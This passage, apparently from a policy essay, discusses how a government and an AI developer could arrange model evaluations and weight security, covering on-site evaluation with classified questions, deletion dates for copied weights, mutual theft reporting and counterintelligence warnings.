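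The government could provide all the help in the table without keeping a copy of the weights. Evaluators could often work on the developer's machines, in a room where they can use classified questions without the company seeing them. Where a copy is unavoidable, as at Los Alamos, the agreement could set a date for deleting it and require each side to report a suspected theft to the other within hours. The government could also promise in the agreement to keep warning the company about foreign spies during a dispute over something else. That promise would be the hardest to enforce, because the company wouldn't know if the government withheld a warning.
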